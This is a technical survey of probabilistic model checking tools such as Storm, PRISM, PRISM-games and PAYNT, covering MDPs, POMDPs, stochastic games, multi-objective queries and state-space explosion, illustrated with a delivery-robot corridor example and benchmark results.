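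Estimating the probability that an event ever happens is harder when the simulator cannot inspect the model. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability of ever seeing heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it isn't, and no finite run of tails is enough to tell which. The user needs extra information, such as a lower bound on the probability of heads per toss when heads is possible. If that bound is 0.01, then 459 tails in a row rule out heads with 99% confidence.

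### Someone has to make the choices

In an MDP, the simulator can follow an existing policy, even a neural network. If no policy is given, many tools pick actions at random with equal probability. For the corridor this gives a crash probability of 0.029, although the true probability ranges from 0 to 0.059 depending on the policy. The estimate is correct for a robot that tosses a coin at every attempt, but it isn't the worst-case probability.

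In *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez proposed sampling policies as well as runs. A table listing an action for every state would take too much memory, so they represent a policy by a single integer. Whenever the simulator reaches a state with k actions, it hashes the integer together with the state and uses the result to select one of the k actions. Each integer always selects the same action in a given state, and different integers give unrelated policies. Including the earlier states in the hash produces policies with memory.

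The tool then simulates many such policies and keeps the best or worst. This requires a stricter statistical test, because if each of 1,000 policies has its own 95% interval, about 50 intervals could be wrong, and the most extreme estimates are the most likely to be wrong. For 95% confidence that all 1,000 estimates are within 0.01 of the true values, the tool needs about 53,000 runs per policy, instead of 18,445 for a single policy.

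Sampling policies bounds the optimum from one side only. If a sampled policy crashes with probability 0.05, the maximum crash probability is at least 0.05, but an unsampled policy may be worse. Sampling can therefore refute a safety requirement that must hold for all policies, but it cannot prove one. An upper bound on the maximum would require the probability of drawing an optimal policy, and computing that is about as hard as the original problem.

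*Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that near-optimal policies are harder to find when they are rarer. In the corridor, half of all integers encode "always fast". If a policy has to make the right choice between two actions in each of 20 states, only about one integer in a million encodes such a policy. With 40 states, the 4.3 billion 32-bit integers probably include none. Smart sampling reduces the work by testing many policies roughly and using the remaining runs on the promising ones, but it can't find a policy that it never draws.

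### Several objectives at once

*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to trade-offs, such as the one between speed and safety in the corridor. The goal is the Pareto front, the set of results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. The tool modes estimates all objectives from the same runs, drops policies that look worse than another on every objective, and re-evaluates the rest with fresh runs so that lucky early results do not bias the answer. As with a single objective, it can guarantee only that the trade-offs it reports are achievable, not that they are the best.

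The simulation tool modes was compared with the model checkers Storm and mcsta on 40 problems. On a model with about 2.7 billion states and two objectives, model checking did not finish within an hour, while modes returned a result in 3 to 11 seconds. On a treasure-hunting model with 532,000 states, modes took at most 22 seconds, compared with nearly four minutes for model checking, and its results were within a factor of 1.35 to 1.71 of the true Pareto front. But on the largest version of a model about carrying breakable bottles, its results were off by a factor of 43 to 117. On a resource-gathering model with only 3,460 states, modes ran out of time after ten minutes, although model checking took a tenth of a second. Different random seeds could also produce noticeably different fronts for the same model.

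Simulation can bound the optimum from both sides if the tool also learns the model. The tool estimates the transition probabilities of each action separately, then computes the lowest and highest values consistent with the data. This takes memory for every state and action, so it suits systems with unknown probabilities better than models that are merely too large. Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier algorithms of this kind checked their confidence intervals repeatedly but treated each check as the only one, which invalidates their correctness proofs. They replaced the intervals with confidence sequences, which remain valid at every sample size at once, and needed on average one fiftieth as many samples as the previous best tool.

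## Which harder properties and models do the tools support?

The methods described so far compute reachability probabilities and expected rewards for Markov chains and MDPs, but users often need more. The robot in the corridor may work continuously, so that its deliveries per hour matter more than the length of one run. It may have to be both quick and safe, it may be unable to detect whether the floor is wet, or it may face an opponent.

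*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, the report on the 2023 tool comparison, describes support for such problems as "in its infancy". Researchers usually test a new algorithm in their own prototype, and most of these prototypes never become stable tools. The 2025 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, however, describes tool support for the newer models as readily available. Tool developers wrote both documents, so neither is an independent assessment. Support also varies widely between problems and has improved for several since 2023.

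### Long-run averages

Suppose the robot carries parcels down the corridor all day. After each delivery it is immediately back at the start with a new parcel, and after a crash a technician needs 60 minutes to put it back. The expected total number of deliveries is infinite under every sensible policy, so it can't show which policy is better. The long-run average can. If r(i) is the reward collected in step i, it is the limit of

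E[ r(1) + r(2) + … + r(n) ] / n

as n grows. Let each step stand for one minute, so that a slow attempt takes three steps and a repair takes 60.

A fast attempt takes one minute, plus an average of 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes of repair. It delivers 0.80 parcels, or 0.80/4 = 0.2 parcels a minute, which is 12 an hour. A slow attempt delivers 0.90 parcels in three minutes, or 18 an hour. Going fast is better only if a repair takes less than about 33 minutes.

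Discounting gives a different answer. If a delivery counts for 0.9 times as much as one made a minute earlier, "always fast" is worth 5.0 parcels and "always slow" 2.4, because the hour lost after a crash is too far in the future to matter much. A discounted reward suits a problem with a short horizon, and a long-run average suits one with no foreseeable end.

For a Markov chain, a tool can solve a system of linear equations for the share of time spent in each state. In an MDP, every run eventually stays in one end component forever, and the average depends only on behaviour in that component. The tool therefore computes the best average inside each end component, then finds the strategy for reaching them that gives the highest expected average. For example, a lift might take the robot to another corridor where it could deliver 24 parcels an hour, but the lift gets stuck permanently with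 probability 0.3. Taking the lift gives an expected average of 0.7 × 24 = 16.8 parcels an hour, so the robot should stay where it is.

Inside an end component, the tool can use linear programming or value iteration. After n rounds, value iteration has computed the highest expected number of deliveries in n minutes from each state. The increase per round approaches the long-run average. The smallest and largest increases over all states are lower and upper bounds on that average, so the tool can stop when they are close enough. According to the 2023 report, such stopping rules for long-run averages are recent.

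The organisers compared three tools on 20 MDPs using a laptop processor and 8 gigabytes of memory. Storm was the fastest on 19 of them. On a consensus protocol with 104,576 states, it took 5 seconds, while MultiGain 2.0, an extension of PRISM that uses linear programming, took more than three minutes. PET, which tries to explore only the relevant part of a model, took 75 minutes. PET was slightly faster than Storm on the remaining model, in which only a very small part mattered, taking 41.5 seconds to Storm's 41.8.

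Storm was also the only tool that accepted negative rewards directly, and it can return exact fractions. This support is close to that for basic properties. But a count of 20 overstates the evidence, because the largest model had fewer than 300,000 states and half of the answers rounded to 0 or 1. Storm 1.10, released in June 2025, improved the long-run computations and the search for end components.

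### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express patterns that no finite part of a run can settle. For the delivery robot, a user might ask for

`Pmax=? [ (G F "done") & (F G !"crash") ]`

where G stands for "always". G F "done" means that deliveries never stop for good, and F G !"crash" means that after some point there are no more crashes. The query asks for the highest probability that both are true.

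To answer it, a program first translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the state labels along a run. An acceptance condition specifies which of the automaton's own states must recur forever and which must eventually stop recurring. The model checker then builds the product of the model and the automaton, in which each state pairs a model state with an automaton state. If the model has 1,000 states and the automaton has four, the product has at most 4,000.

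The next step is to find the accepting end components, where a policy can satisfy the acceptance condition forever. The maximum probability of satisfying the formula is the maximum probability of reaching one of them, so the last step is an ordinary reachability calculation. For the robot, going slow forever gives an accepting end component, because it contains "done" and never leads to a crash. The robot can always get there, if necessary after a repair, so the maximum probability is 1. The minimum is 0, because a robot that always goes fast will keep crashing.

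For years the translation was the bottleneck. In ordinary verification, the automaton may guess the future, for instance that there will be no more crashes, and it accepts a run if some sequence of guesses turns out right. In a product with an MDP, this can give wrong probabilities, because whether another crash will happen is still undetermined when the automaton guesses. The automaton must therefore be deterministic, or at least severely limited in its guessing, and removing the guesses can make it enormous.

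*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* reports that in about 2013, PRISM translated one fairness requirement into an automaton with four states. Translating two such requirements together produced more than ten thousand states, and with three the program had not finished after a week. Newer translators construct suitable automata directly, or allow only a restricted form of guessing, and scale about as well as the translators for ordinary verification.

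PRISM has supported LTL since 2009 and has been able to call external LTL translators since 2015, according to its changelog. Storm uses the external translator Spot. Because model checkers can share translators, the organisers saw little point in a speed contest and did not run one. They point instead to a shortage of realistic models that come with difficult LTL formulas, although such formulas and probabilistic models are each plentiful on their own.

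PRISM can also compute the expected reward accumulated until an LTL formula becomes true, but only if a finite part of a run is enough to show that the formula holds, as with "fetch the key and then open the door". No finite part of a run is enough for the robot's formula above, so PRISM cannot compute this reward for it.

### Several objectives at once

The quickest policy in the corridor is not the safest, so the designer has to choose a compromise. Here are five policies for a single run:

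| Policy | Crash probability | Expected minutes until the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| always slow | 0 | 3.33 |
| slow once, then fast | 0.0059 | 3.12 |
| fast half the time, at random | 0.0286 | 2.29 |
| fast once, then slow | 0.0500 | 1.50 |
| always fast | 0.0588 | 1.18 |

All five lie on a straight line that no policy can improve on, which is the Pareto front of this problem. Along this line, each additional percentage point of crash probability saves 22 seconds. In larger models the front usually has several straight pieces with different slopes.

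Tools answer three kinds of questions about such trade-offs. An achievability query asks whether some policy meets all the given limits, for example at most a 3% chance of a crash and at most 2.5 minutes. A Pareto query asks for the whole front. A numerical query optimises one quantity and limits the others:

`multi(R{"time"}min=? [ C ], P<=0.01 [ F "crash" ])`

The answer here is 2.97 minutes. To achieve it, the robot has to go fast in about 18% of its attempts, chosen at random. If random choices are unacceptable, the best policy is to go slow once and then fast, which takes 3.12 minutes. Storm can restrict the search to policies without random choices and with limited memory.

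The standard method combines several objectives into one by weighting them. If a crash counts as 10 minutes, "always fast" totals 1.18 + 0.0588 × 10 = 1.76 minutes and "always slow" totals 3.33, so fast is better. If a crash counts as 60 minutes, fast totals 4.71 and slow is better. Each choice of weights gives an ordinary MDP problem, whose solution provides one point on the front and a line that no policy can cross. The tool tries further weights until the points and the lines are close enough together.

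Earlier methods put all objectives into one linear program. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) credits Forejt and colleagues with the more efficient value-iteration version. The paper also extends the approach to convex functions of the total rewards, so that the penalty for a delay can grow faster than the delay.

The 2023 comparison included 46 achievability queries about reachability and total rewards, from eight families of models. EPMC, PRISM and Storm all supported them and used the method of Forejt and colleagues by default. The tools gave different answers on whether the limits were achievable for 12 of the 46 queries. The organisers kept these queries in the speed comparison because finding the correct answers was not trivial. Storm was the fastest, but the comparison includes times for answers that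 may be wrong.

The report does not explain the disagreements. One plausible cause is ordinary value iteration, whose stopping rule does not bound the error. If the limits lie close to the front, a small error can change the answer from yes to no. Another possible cause is that the tools read the same model differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that their tests of the common UMB format exposed many subtle differences between the tools' import and export functions. By contrast, MultiGain and Storm agreed on all 20 queries about long-run averages and shares of time.

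A certificate would let a user settle such a disagreement. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) develops one for combinations of LTL-type requirements, such as requiring a server to answer every request with probability above 0.9 and to fail with probability below 0.01. The certificate covers the end components, the requirements that each can satisfy, and the final reachability problem.

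Baier and colleagues' software, which builds on Storm, can also search for a smallest witness, a part of the model that satisfies the query by itself. The witness helps a user see why the answer is yes. The search takes a lot of computation because it requires solving an integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

PRISM has supported multi-objective queries since 2012 but can draw the Pareto front for only two objectives. Storm can do so for more than two and also handles bounds on accumulated rewards. Since version 1.11, released in September 2025, Storm can export the policy that achieves a given compromise, which a designer needs in order to implement it. Storm 1.12 further improved multi-objective model checking in March 2026.

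### When the policy cannot see the state

Suppose the corridor floor is either dry or wet, with equal probability, and stays that way throughout the run. A fast attempt then has these results:

| Floor | Done | Back at the start | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| wet | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Slow attempts work equally well on dry and wet floors. If the floor's condition is part of the MDP's state, the tool will find a policy that goes fast on a dry floor and slow on a wet one. With this policy, the robot never crashes and takes 2.22 minutes on average. But if the robot has no moisture sensor, it can't follow this policy, and the only way to rule out a crash is always to go slow, which takes 3.33 minutes. An MDP analysis can therefore report better performance than the real system can achieve.

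In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the policy sees only observations, and several states can produce the same one. The policy can still learn from what happens. Being back at the start after a fast attempt is twice as likely on a wet floor, so each such failure doubles the odds that the floor is wet. The probability of a wet floor rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 4/5 and 8/9. A probability distribution over the possible states is called a belief. If b is the probability of a wet floor, the new belief after a failed fast attempt is

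b′ = 0.20b / (0.20b + 0.10(1 − b)).

The chance that the next fast attempt ends in a crash rises accordingly, from 0.05 to 0.067, 0.08 and 0.089.

Every POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. This belief MDP is fully observable because the robot can always calculate its belief. But even in this small example, the robot can reach infinitely many beliefs, so value iteration can't cover them all.

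No algorithm can decide in general whether some POMDP policy stays safe forever with a probability above a given threshold, as Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) recall in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*. They also prove that if such a policy exists, then one with finite memory exists too. A program that tries all finite-memory policies, smallest first, would therefore eventually find one that works if there is one, but would otherwise run forever. The question becomes decidable if the number of steps is limited. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) instead restricts the kind of POMDP.

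#### Bounds from both sides

The tools compute bounds instead. One method covers the space of beliefs with a grid. With a resolution of four, the grid for the wet floor contains the probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The belief 2/3 is not on the grid, so the tool randomly replaces it with belief 0.5, with probability 1/3, or belief 0.75, with probability 2/3. The average is still 2/3, but the robot now has information it would not have in reality. More information can only help, so the result is an upper bound on a maximum or a lower bound on a minimum.

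The bound from the other side needs a policy that the robot can follow. PRISM evaluates the policy it found on the grid. Storm explores a chosen number of beliefs, starting from the initial one, and wherever it stops, it uses the value of a simple policy that relies only on observations. Both bounds usually improve with more computation, but there is no guarantee that a tool can bring them as close together as the user wants.

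Sometimes the lower and upper bounds meet quickly. Volk and colleagues turned the Orchard game into a POMDP in which the players can't see how much fruit is on a tree, only whether any is left. It has as many states as the original game but only 546 observations. Both bounds on the winning probability were 0.63135, the same as in the original game, because the players can keep count. In a variant, someone secretly steals fruit before the game starts. The winning probability is then 0.65986, compared with 0.66574 if the players could see how much fruit is left. The calculation for this variant took much longer than the first.

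#### Controllers with a few memory states

PAYNT, a tool that uses Storm internally, searches directly for a finite-state controller, which is a policy with a fixed number of memory states. For example, "go fast, but after the first failure go slow forever" needs two. Fixing the controller turns the POMDP into a finite Markov chain, which is easy to check, so the hard part is the search. PAYNT returns a policy with a known value, but it can't show that no better policy exists.

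The 2023 comparison tested each tool on one small benchmark with default settings, one hour of time and 32 gigabytes of memory:

| Tool | Benchmark | Setting varied | Highest value before the tool ran out of time or memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | grid of length 4 | resolution of the belief grid | 11 |
| Storm | refuelling problem of length 10 | resolution of the belief grid | 5 |
| PAYNT | grid with obstacles, length 4 | memory states of the controller | 5 |

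The rows can't be compared with each other because the problems differ. The organisers say that tuning the settings usually helps. PRISM's bounds also did not improve steadily, because a resolution of 3 happened to suit the problem and gave unusually good results. For PAYNT, the first additional memory states improved the controller greatly, but later ones mostly added computing time.

In 2026, Chakraborty and colleagues still described tool support for POMDPs as limited. Their prototype combines sampling with model checking. A planner called DESPOT simulates possible futures and selects an action for a given history of observations. A learning algorithm generalises from these actions to a finite-state controller, and Storm checks whether the controller is safe enough. If it isn't, Storm returns runs that violate the requirement, and the learning algorithm uses them to find a history where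 the controller's action differs from the planner's.

In the introductory example, a robot on a grid of four by three cells sees only the colour of its cell. It has to move right three times, and each move fails with probability 0.1, leaving it in place. Because the robot can't tell whether a move worked, its controller has it try to move right three times and then patrol up and down. All three moves succeed with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, after which the robot can stay safe forever. The controller needs only four memory states.

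The guarantee comes entirely from the final check by Storm, so it holds even if the planner's advice is poor. The method always finds a solution if the advice is good enough and amounts to a finite-memory policy. Otherwise it may run forever. The prototype solved some problems that existing verification tools found difficult, but Chakraborty and colleagues recommend it as one method among several.

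POMDP tools from artificial intelligence research scale better, but they usually discount rewards or compute only a limited number of steps ahead. PRISM added support for POMDPs in March 2021, according to its news page, and also accepts partially observable probabilistic timed automata. Storm's POMDP support is still under active development.

### Players with different aims

An MDP has one decision-maker, or several with the same aim. A stochastic game divides the choices among players whose aims may conflict. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there. In a concurrent game, the players choose at the same time without knowing each other's choices.

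Suppose an intruder picks one of two doors and a guard watches one of them. If they pick different doors, the intruder gets in. If they pick the same one, the guard catches the intruder with probability 0.5, and otherwise they both start over. The intruder's chance of getting in depends on who knows what:

| Order of moves | Highest probability of getting in |
|---|---|
| the intruder picks first and the guard sees it | 0 |
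| both pick at the same time | 2/3 |
| the guard picks first and the intruder sees it | 1 |

The first and last rows are turn-based games. In PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, the query for all three rows is `<<intruder>> Pmax=? [ F "inside" ]`. The intruder, named in the angle brackets, maximises the probability, and the guard minimises it.

Turn-based games need only a small change to value iteration: the tool takes the maximum in one player's states and the minimum in the other's. For concurrent games, each update requires solving a small game. If x is the intruder's chance from the start, picking the same door is worth 0.5x and picking different doors is worth 1. Both players should toss a coin, so

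x = 0.5 × 0.5x + 0.5 × 1,

which gives 2/3. Value iteration produces 0.5, 0.625, 0.656 and so on. With more actions, the tool has to solve a linear program for every state in every round, which makes concurrent games much more expensive.

#### How far the solvers get

The 2023 comparison used 16 turn-based games with a limit of ten minutes, one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory. These are four of the results, in seconds:

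| Game | States | PRISM-games, symbolic engine | Tempest | PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe navigation | 17,052,941 | 111 | timeout | timeout |
| investors | 14,569,251 | 63 | 171 | timeout |
| investors, smaller | 4,058,751 | 19 | 40 | 153 |
| many end components | 75,002 | timeout | 99 | timeout |

PRISM-games solved the largest game with its symbolic engine, which stores regular models in compressed form. Tempest, an extension of Storm, was usually faster than the uncompressed version of PRISM-games. Tempest and PRISM-games both use plain value iteration, so neither guarantees the accuracy of its results. PET guarantees an error of at most 10^-6, and the largest game it solved had about four million states.

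The last row shows that the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. This game has many end components, and only Tempest solved it within the limit. End components are harder to handle in games than in MDPs because a tool can't always merge one into a single state. One player may want to leave while the other controls the exits, and the states inside can then have different values.

The choice of program also affected speed. PET and an extension of PRISM-games both used interval iteration, were written in the same programming language and used the same code to build the model, but PET was much faster on many of the games. The organisers attributed the difference entirely to engineering.

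#### Equilibria and concurrent games

In some games, the players' goals are not directly opposed. For example, two robots may want to pass through the same doorway in opposite directions, and both lose if they collide. The user may then want a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. *PRISM-games 3.0* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) introduced support for concurrent games and equilibria. If there are several equilibria, the tool can look for one with the highest total benefit.

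Version 3.2, from November 2023, added correlated equilibria, in which the players act on a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. It also added fair equilibria, for users who care how evenly the benefits are shared, and the symbolic engine for turn-based games.

Results for concurrent games can be inaccurate because the usual stopping rule for value iteration is no safer for them than for MDPs. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) gives the first sound stopping rule, based on an upper bound that also converges to the true value. The paper leaves an efficient implementation in PRISM-games to future work.

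Researchers still use PRISM-games as a base for experiments. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends it to games with uncertain probabilities. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies players who share a goal but must randomise separately. Such players can be weaker than a single player who controls all of them, because they can't coordinate their random choices.

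The established tools cannot analyze games in which players see only part of the state. The UMB format can store such games, but Andriushchenko and colleagues list them among the combinations that still lack tool support. This is a serious gap for security analysis, because an attacker and a defender rarely know everything about each other.

### How mature each case is

In the table, "maintained" means that Andriushchenko and colleagues listed the tool in 2026 among those that support UMB or soon will. EPMC, MultiGain and Tempest also cover some of the cases. The benchmark numbers come from the 2023 comparison.

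| Case | Maintained tools | Guarantee available | Benchmarks | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long-run averages | 4 (Storm, PET, mcsta, PRISM-games), for different models | exact or within a chosen error, but none for games | 20, all MDPs | nearly mature |
| LTL | 2 (PRISM, Storm) | depends on the final reachability calculation | none, and few models with difficult formulas | mature algorithms, little testing |
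| several objectives | 3 (PRISM, Storm, PRISM-games) | certificates in research software | 66, with conflicting answers on 12 | usable, but needs a second check |
| POMDPs | 3 (PRISM, Storm, PAYNT) | lower and upper bounds that may stay far apart, or a policy with a known value | 3, one per tool | early, for small models |
| turn-based games | 2 (PRISM-games, PET) | within 10^-6 (PET) | 16 | usable |
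| concurrent games | 1 (PRISM-games) | sound stopping rule published, efficient implementation left to future work | none | early |
| partially observable games | 0 | none | none | research only |

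## How large a model can the tools handle?

The corridor has three states and Orchard has 22,469, and a tool solves either in a fraction of a second. Models of real systems are often far larger, because each new component multiplies the number of states. Ten components with ten states each have 10^10 combinations, and an eleventh makes it 10^11. Each measurement also multiplies the number of states. If a controller reads four sensors and the modeller divides each reading into 100 bins, there are 100^4 = 10^8 states. Halving the width of the bins multiplies this by 16.

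This growth is called state-space explosion. The tool doesn't have to store any unreachable combinations, but the growth usually remains exponential. Baier, Daum and colleagues (2012) encountered it in *Chiefly Symmetric* when they analysed operating-system code. Plain probabilistic model checking soon reached its limits as they added processes, even when the processes hardly affected each other.

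### What 100 million states cost in memory

Most tools now list every state and transition explicitly, as Andriushchenko and colleagues report. A complete table of transition probabilities for 10^8 states would have 10^16 entries, nearly all of them zero. Tools therefore use a sparse matrix, which contains only the possible transitions and an index showing where the entries for each state begin. Suppose every state has two actions with three possible outcomes each:

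| Stored data | Number | Bytes each | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| probability and successor of each branch | 6 × 10^8 | 12 | 7.2 |
| index of choices | 2 × 10^8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| index of states | 10^8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| lower and upper bound for each state | 2 × 10^8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| total | | | 11.2 |

This fits into the memory of an ordinary laptop. The same calculation for the ten components, with 10^10 states, gives more than a terabyte.

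The number of branches matters as much as the number of states. If each of the four sensor readings can stay in its bin or move to either neighbouring bin, a single action has 3^4 = 81 possible outcomes. Even with only one action per state, the branches alone take 97 gigabytes.

While building the model, the tool must also store the states it has already visited. Four readings with 100 bins each fit into 28 bits, so 10^8 states stored compactly take less than half a gigabyte, plus some overhead for lookup. The original engine of Momba, a Python library for quantitative models, uses at least 16 bytes per variable, so the same states take at least 6.4 gigabytes.

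### How often the tools can build a model

The 2023 tool comparison measured how long several engines took to build complete state spaces. The organisers began with 229 discrete-time benchmarks and dropped 25 that no tool could build, because each tool either ran out of time or did not support them. The computer had 16 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory, and the time limit was 30 minutes. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* gives these results for the other 204:

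| Engine | Built | Unsupported | Timeout | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, explicit | 202 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Storm, using decision diagrams | 195 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Modest Toolset | 194 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Momba, new sequential engine | 159 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Momba, new parallel engine | 154 | 45 | 5 | 0 |

Momba's parallel engine was on average 9.1 times as fast as its sequential version and was the fastest of all on large models, but it timed out on five benchmarks that the sequential version completed. Among the single-core engines, the Modest Toolset's was almost always the fastest.

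Storm's explicit engine built the state spaces of 99% of the 204 benchmarks, but the success rate for new industrial models is likely to be lower. Counting the 25 dropped benchmarks as failures reduces the rate to 88%. The test also covered only the first step, building the state space, and did not include computing any probabilities.

Benchmark results also depend on how the models were selected. A model usually enters a public collection after someone has managed to analyse it, often by leaving out details that made it too large. Researchers then filter the collection further. To compare algorithms, Hartmanns and colleagues took from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set only problems whose state space both Storm and mcsta could build within five minutes. For their main set of 80, they also required at least one algorithm to finish within two minutes. These limits are sensible for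 that purpose, but they exclude the models that give users the most trouble. The researchers also found no MDPs with non-trivial end components among the problems they took from the collection, so good results on those problems are weak evidence about models that have such components.

### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram can represent a huge set of states without listing them. It encodes each state as a string of bits and stores the set as a graph of tests on those bits, merging identical parts of the graph. In the model with ten components, the first component has failed in 10^9 of the 10^10 states, but the diagram for this set only has to test the four bits that describe that component. Multi-terminal diagrams can also store transition probabilities, because they have numbers at their ends instead of yes or no.

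Decision diagrams work well if the model has a regular structure. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite a study of the Bluetooth protocol in which researchers built and analysed several Markov chains with more than 10^10 states each. The size of a diagram also depends on the order in which it tests the variables. A diagram that checks whether two 20-bit counters are equal needs only 62 nodes if it alternates between the bits of the two counters, but more than three million if it tests all the bits of one counter first.

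The results of a calculation are often harder to compress than the model, because the probability of reaching a target may be different in every state. PRISM therefore has a hybrid engine, which stores the transitions in a diagram and the values in an ordinary array. At eight bytes per state, an array for 10^10 states takes 80 gigabytes.

### A satellite with up to 254 state machines

In *Model checking of spacecraft operational designs*, Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues (2025) tested how well several tools handle a satellite model from engineering practice. They work mainly at the German Aerospace Center, where engineers develop early spacecraft designs in joint sessions of about four hours. In the model, each part of the satellite, such as a battery, a thruster or the attitude control system, is a small state machine with modes like "off" and "on", and constraints forbid certain combinations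 of modes. The main question was whether the satellite can reach a deadlock, a state from which no part can change its mode.

The smallest version has nine state machines and 3,273 states. The largest has 254 machines and 5.9 × 10^78 states, so each additional machine roughly doubles the number of states. With limits of 30 minutes and 10 gigabytes, the largest designs that the tools could check for deadlocks were:

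| Engine | Messages between machines | State machines |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, explicit | none | 19 |
| Storm, explicit | none | 24 |
| SPIN, explicit | none | 27 |
| PRISM, Storm and NuSMV, decision diagrams | none | 254 |
| Storm, decision diagrams | received immediately | 254 |
| Storm, decision diagrams | queued, one per channel | 37 |
| Storm, decision diagrams | queued, up to three per channel | 26 |

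SPIN and NuSMV are model checkers for systems without probabilities. If the number of states grows evenly, 24 machines have about 10^8 states, which is consistent with the memory estimate above.

Message queues add many states to a model because each state must include the queues' contents. A queue for two types of message has 7 possible contents if it holds up to two messages and 15 if it holds up to three, and each additional queue multiplies the state space further.

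The 254-machine result does not show that the tools can handle probabilistic models of that size. The satellite model has no probabilities, and checking it for deadlocks needs no numerical calculation. Chrszon and colleagues also enlarged it by copying the same few types of machine, which made it unusually regular and so well suited to decision diagrams. They first had to optimise the order of the tests in these diagrams, using an extended version of PRISM because the standard version could not do this automatically.

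The study is still encouraging for early design work, where the researchers expect most designs to be much smaller than 250 machines. While they were building the model, the tools almost instantly found several unintended deadlocks in the nine-machine version. Some came from simple modelling mistakes and others from real design errors. The deadlocks would have been difficult to find by simulation because they required a very specific order of events.

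### Merging states that behave alike

Symmetry reduction treats identical components as interchangeable. In the earlier example with two repairable units, the state "one working" covers two situations because it doesn't matter which unit has failed. If ten components with ten states each are identical, the model only has to record how many of them are in each state, which reduces 10^10 states to 92,378. If the property refers to one particular component, the tool has to track that component separately and needs 486,200 states. If every component has its own failure rate, the method doesn't help.

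Bisimulation minimisation is more general. It merges states that have the same labels and the same probabilities of moving to each group of merged states, so every PCTL or LTL property keeps its value. However, an explicit tool usually has to build the full model before it can merge anything, so minimisation doesn't help if the full model does not fit into memory. Hartmanns and colleagues found that for almost all of their 80 problems, computing the reduction took more time than it saved. Minimisation is more useful when the calculation that follows is slow, as in the earlier Bitcoin example.

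Few states in realistic models behave exactly alike. Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga (2026), in *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, therefore preserve the answer to only one chosen property. If the property is that every request eventually gets a response, a request followed directly by a response has the same effect on it as the response alone. The tool can replace the two steps with one, multiplying their probabilities, and delete the state in between if no other path leads to it. In their introductory example this reduces six states to four, although bisimulation cannot merge any of them.

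The prototype was up to 18 times as fast as Storm alone and helped most with complicated properties. It works only for Markov chains, not for MDPs.

### Leaving states out

Simulation stores almost no states, but it handles rare events and nondeterministic choices poorly. Partial exploration is a compromise that stores only the states that matter most for the answer. PET, for example, uses the trivial bounds 0 and 1 for the value of each unexplored state. If the probability of leaving the explored part is at most 10^-7 under every policy, the unexplored states can change the result by at most 10^-7.

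This works well if most runs stay within a small part of the model. If the runs spread over most of it, the tool has to explore nearly everything, and the extra bookkeeping slows it down. In the long-run average test described earlier, PET beat Storm only on a model where a very small part mattered.

Tools have to leave out some states of infinite models, such as chemical models with unlimited numbers of molecules. STAMINA estimates the probability of reaching each state as it explores and stops following a path when the estimate falls below a threshold. PRISM or Storm then analyses the finite part. Suppose that, within the time limit, a run has probability 0.300 of reaching the target without leaving this part, and probability 0.001 of leaving before it reaches the target. The true probability of reaching the target then lies between a lower bound of 0.300, which counts the runs that leave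 as failures, and an upper bound of 0.301, which counts them as successes.

The user chooses how narrow this interval should be, and a narrower one takes longer. A deadline matters here because without one, runs of many such models would eventually leave any finite part, making the upper bound useless. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest exporting the resulting partial model once and then using several copies of Storm or PRISM to check dozens of properties on it in parallel.

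SeQuaiA, another tool for chemical models, groups molecule counts into ranges. It can analyse complex standard benchmarks in a fraction of a second, but its fastest engine returns only the order of magnitude of a probability. That precision is often enough for a biologist, but not for someone who has to prove that a failure rate is below a legal limit.

### Dividing the work

Compositional reasoning avoids building the combined model. Suppose each of the ten components fails with probability at most 0.001, regardless of what the others do. The probability that at least one fails is then at most 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. The tool analyses ten models with ten states each instead of one with 10^10 states.

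A component is usually reliable only under certain conditions, for instance if it never receives more than three messages at once. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the user must also prove that the other components satisfy these conditions. This works best if the components interact in few ways, because otherwise the conditions can become as complicated as the components themselves. Finding suitable conditions is often the hardest part.

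Some tools combine components gradually and simplify the result at each step. According to Budde and colleagues, the fault tree simulator DFTRES replaces two components with a minimised combination if the combined model will have fewer than 256 states.

If a model has no useful structure but is too large for memory, mcsta can store parts of it on disk. Matsumoto and colleagues cite several recent studies in which model checkers slowed down considerably once a model no longer fit into memory. A solid-state drive that reads three gigabytes per second needs about six minutes to read the terabyte-sized model with ten components. If value iteration read the whole model in every round and needed 70,681 rounds, as the earlier consensus protocol did, reading alone would take about ten months. The tool therefore has to do as much work as possible on one part before loading the next, which is difficult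 if transitions constantly lead from one part to another.

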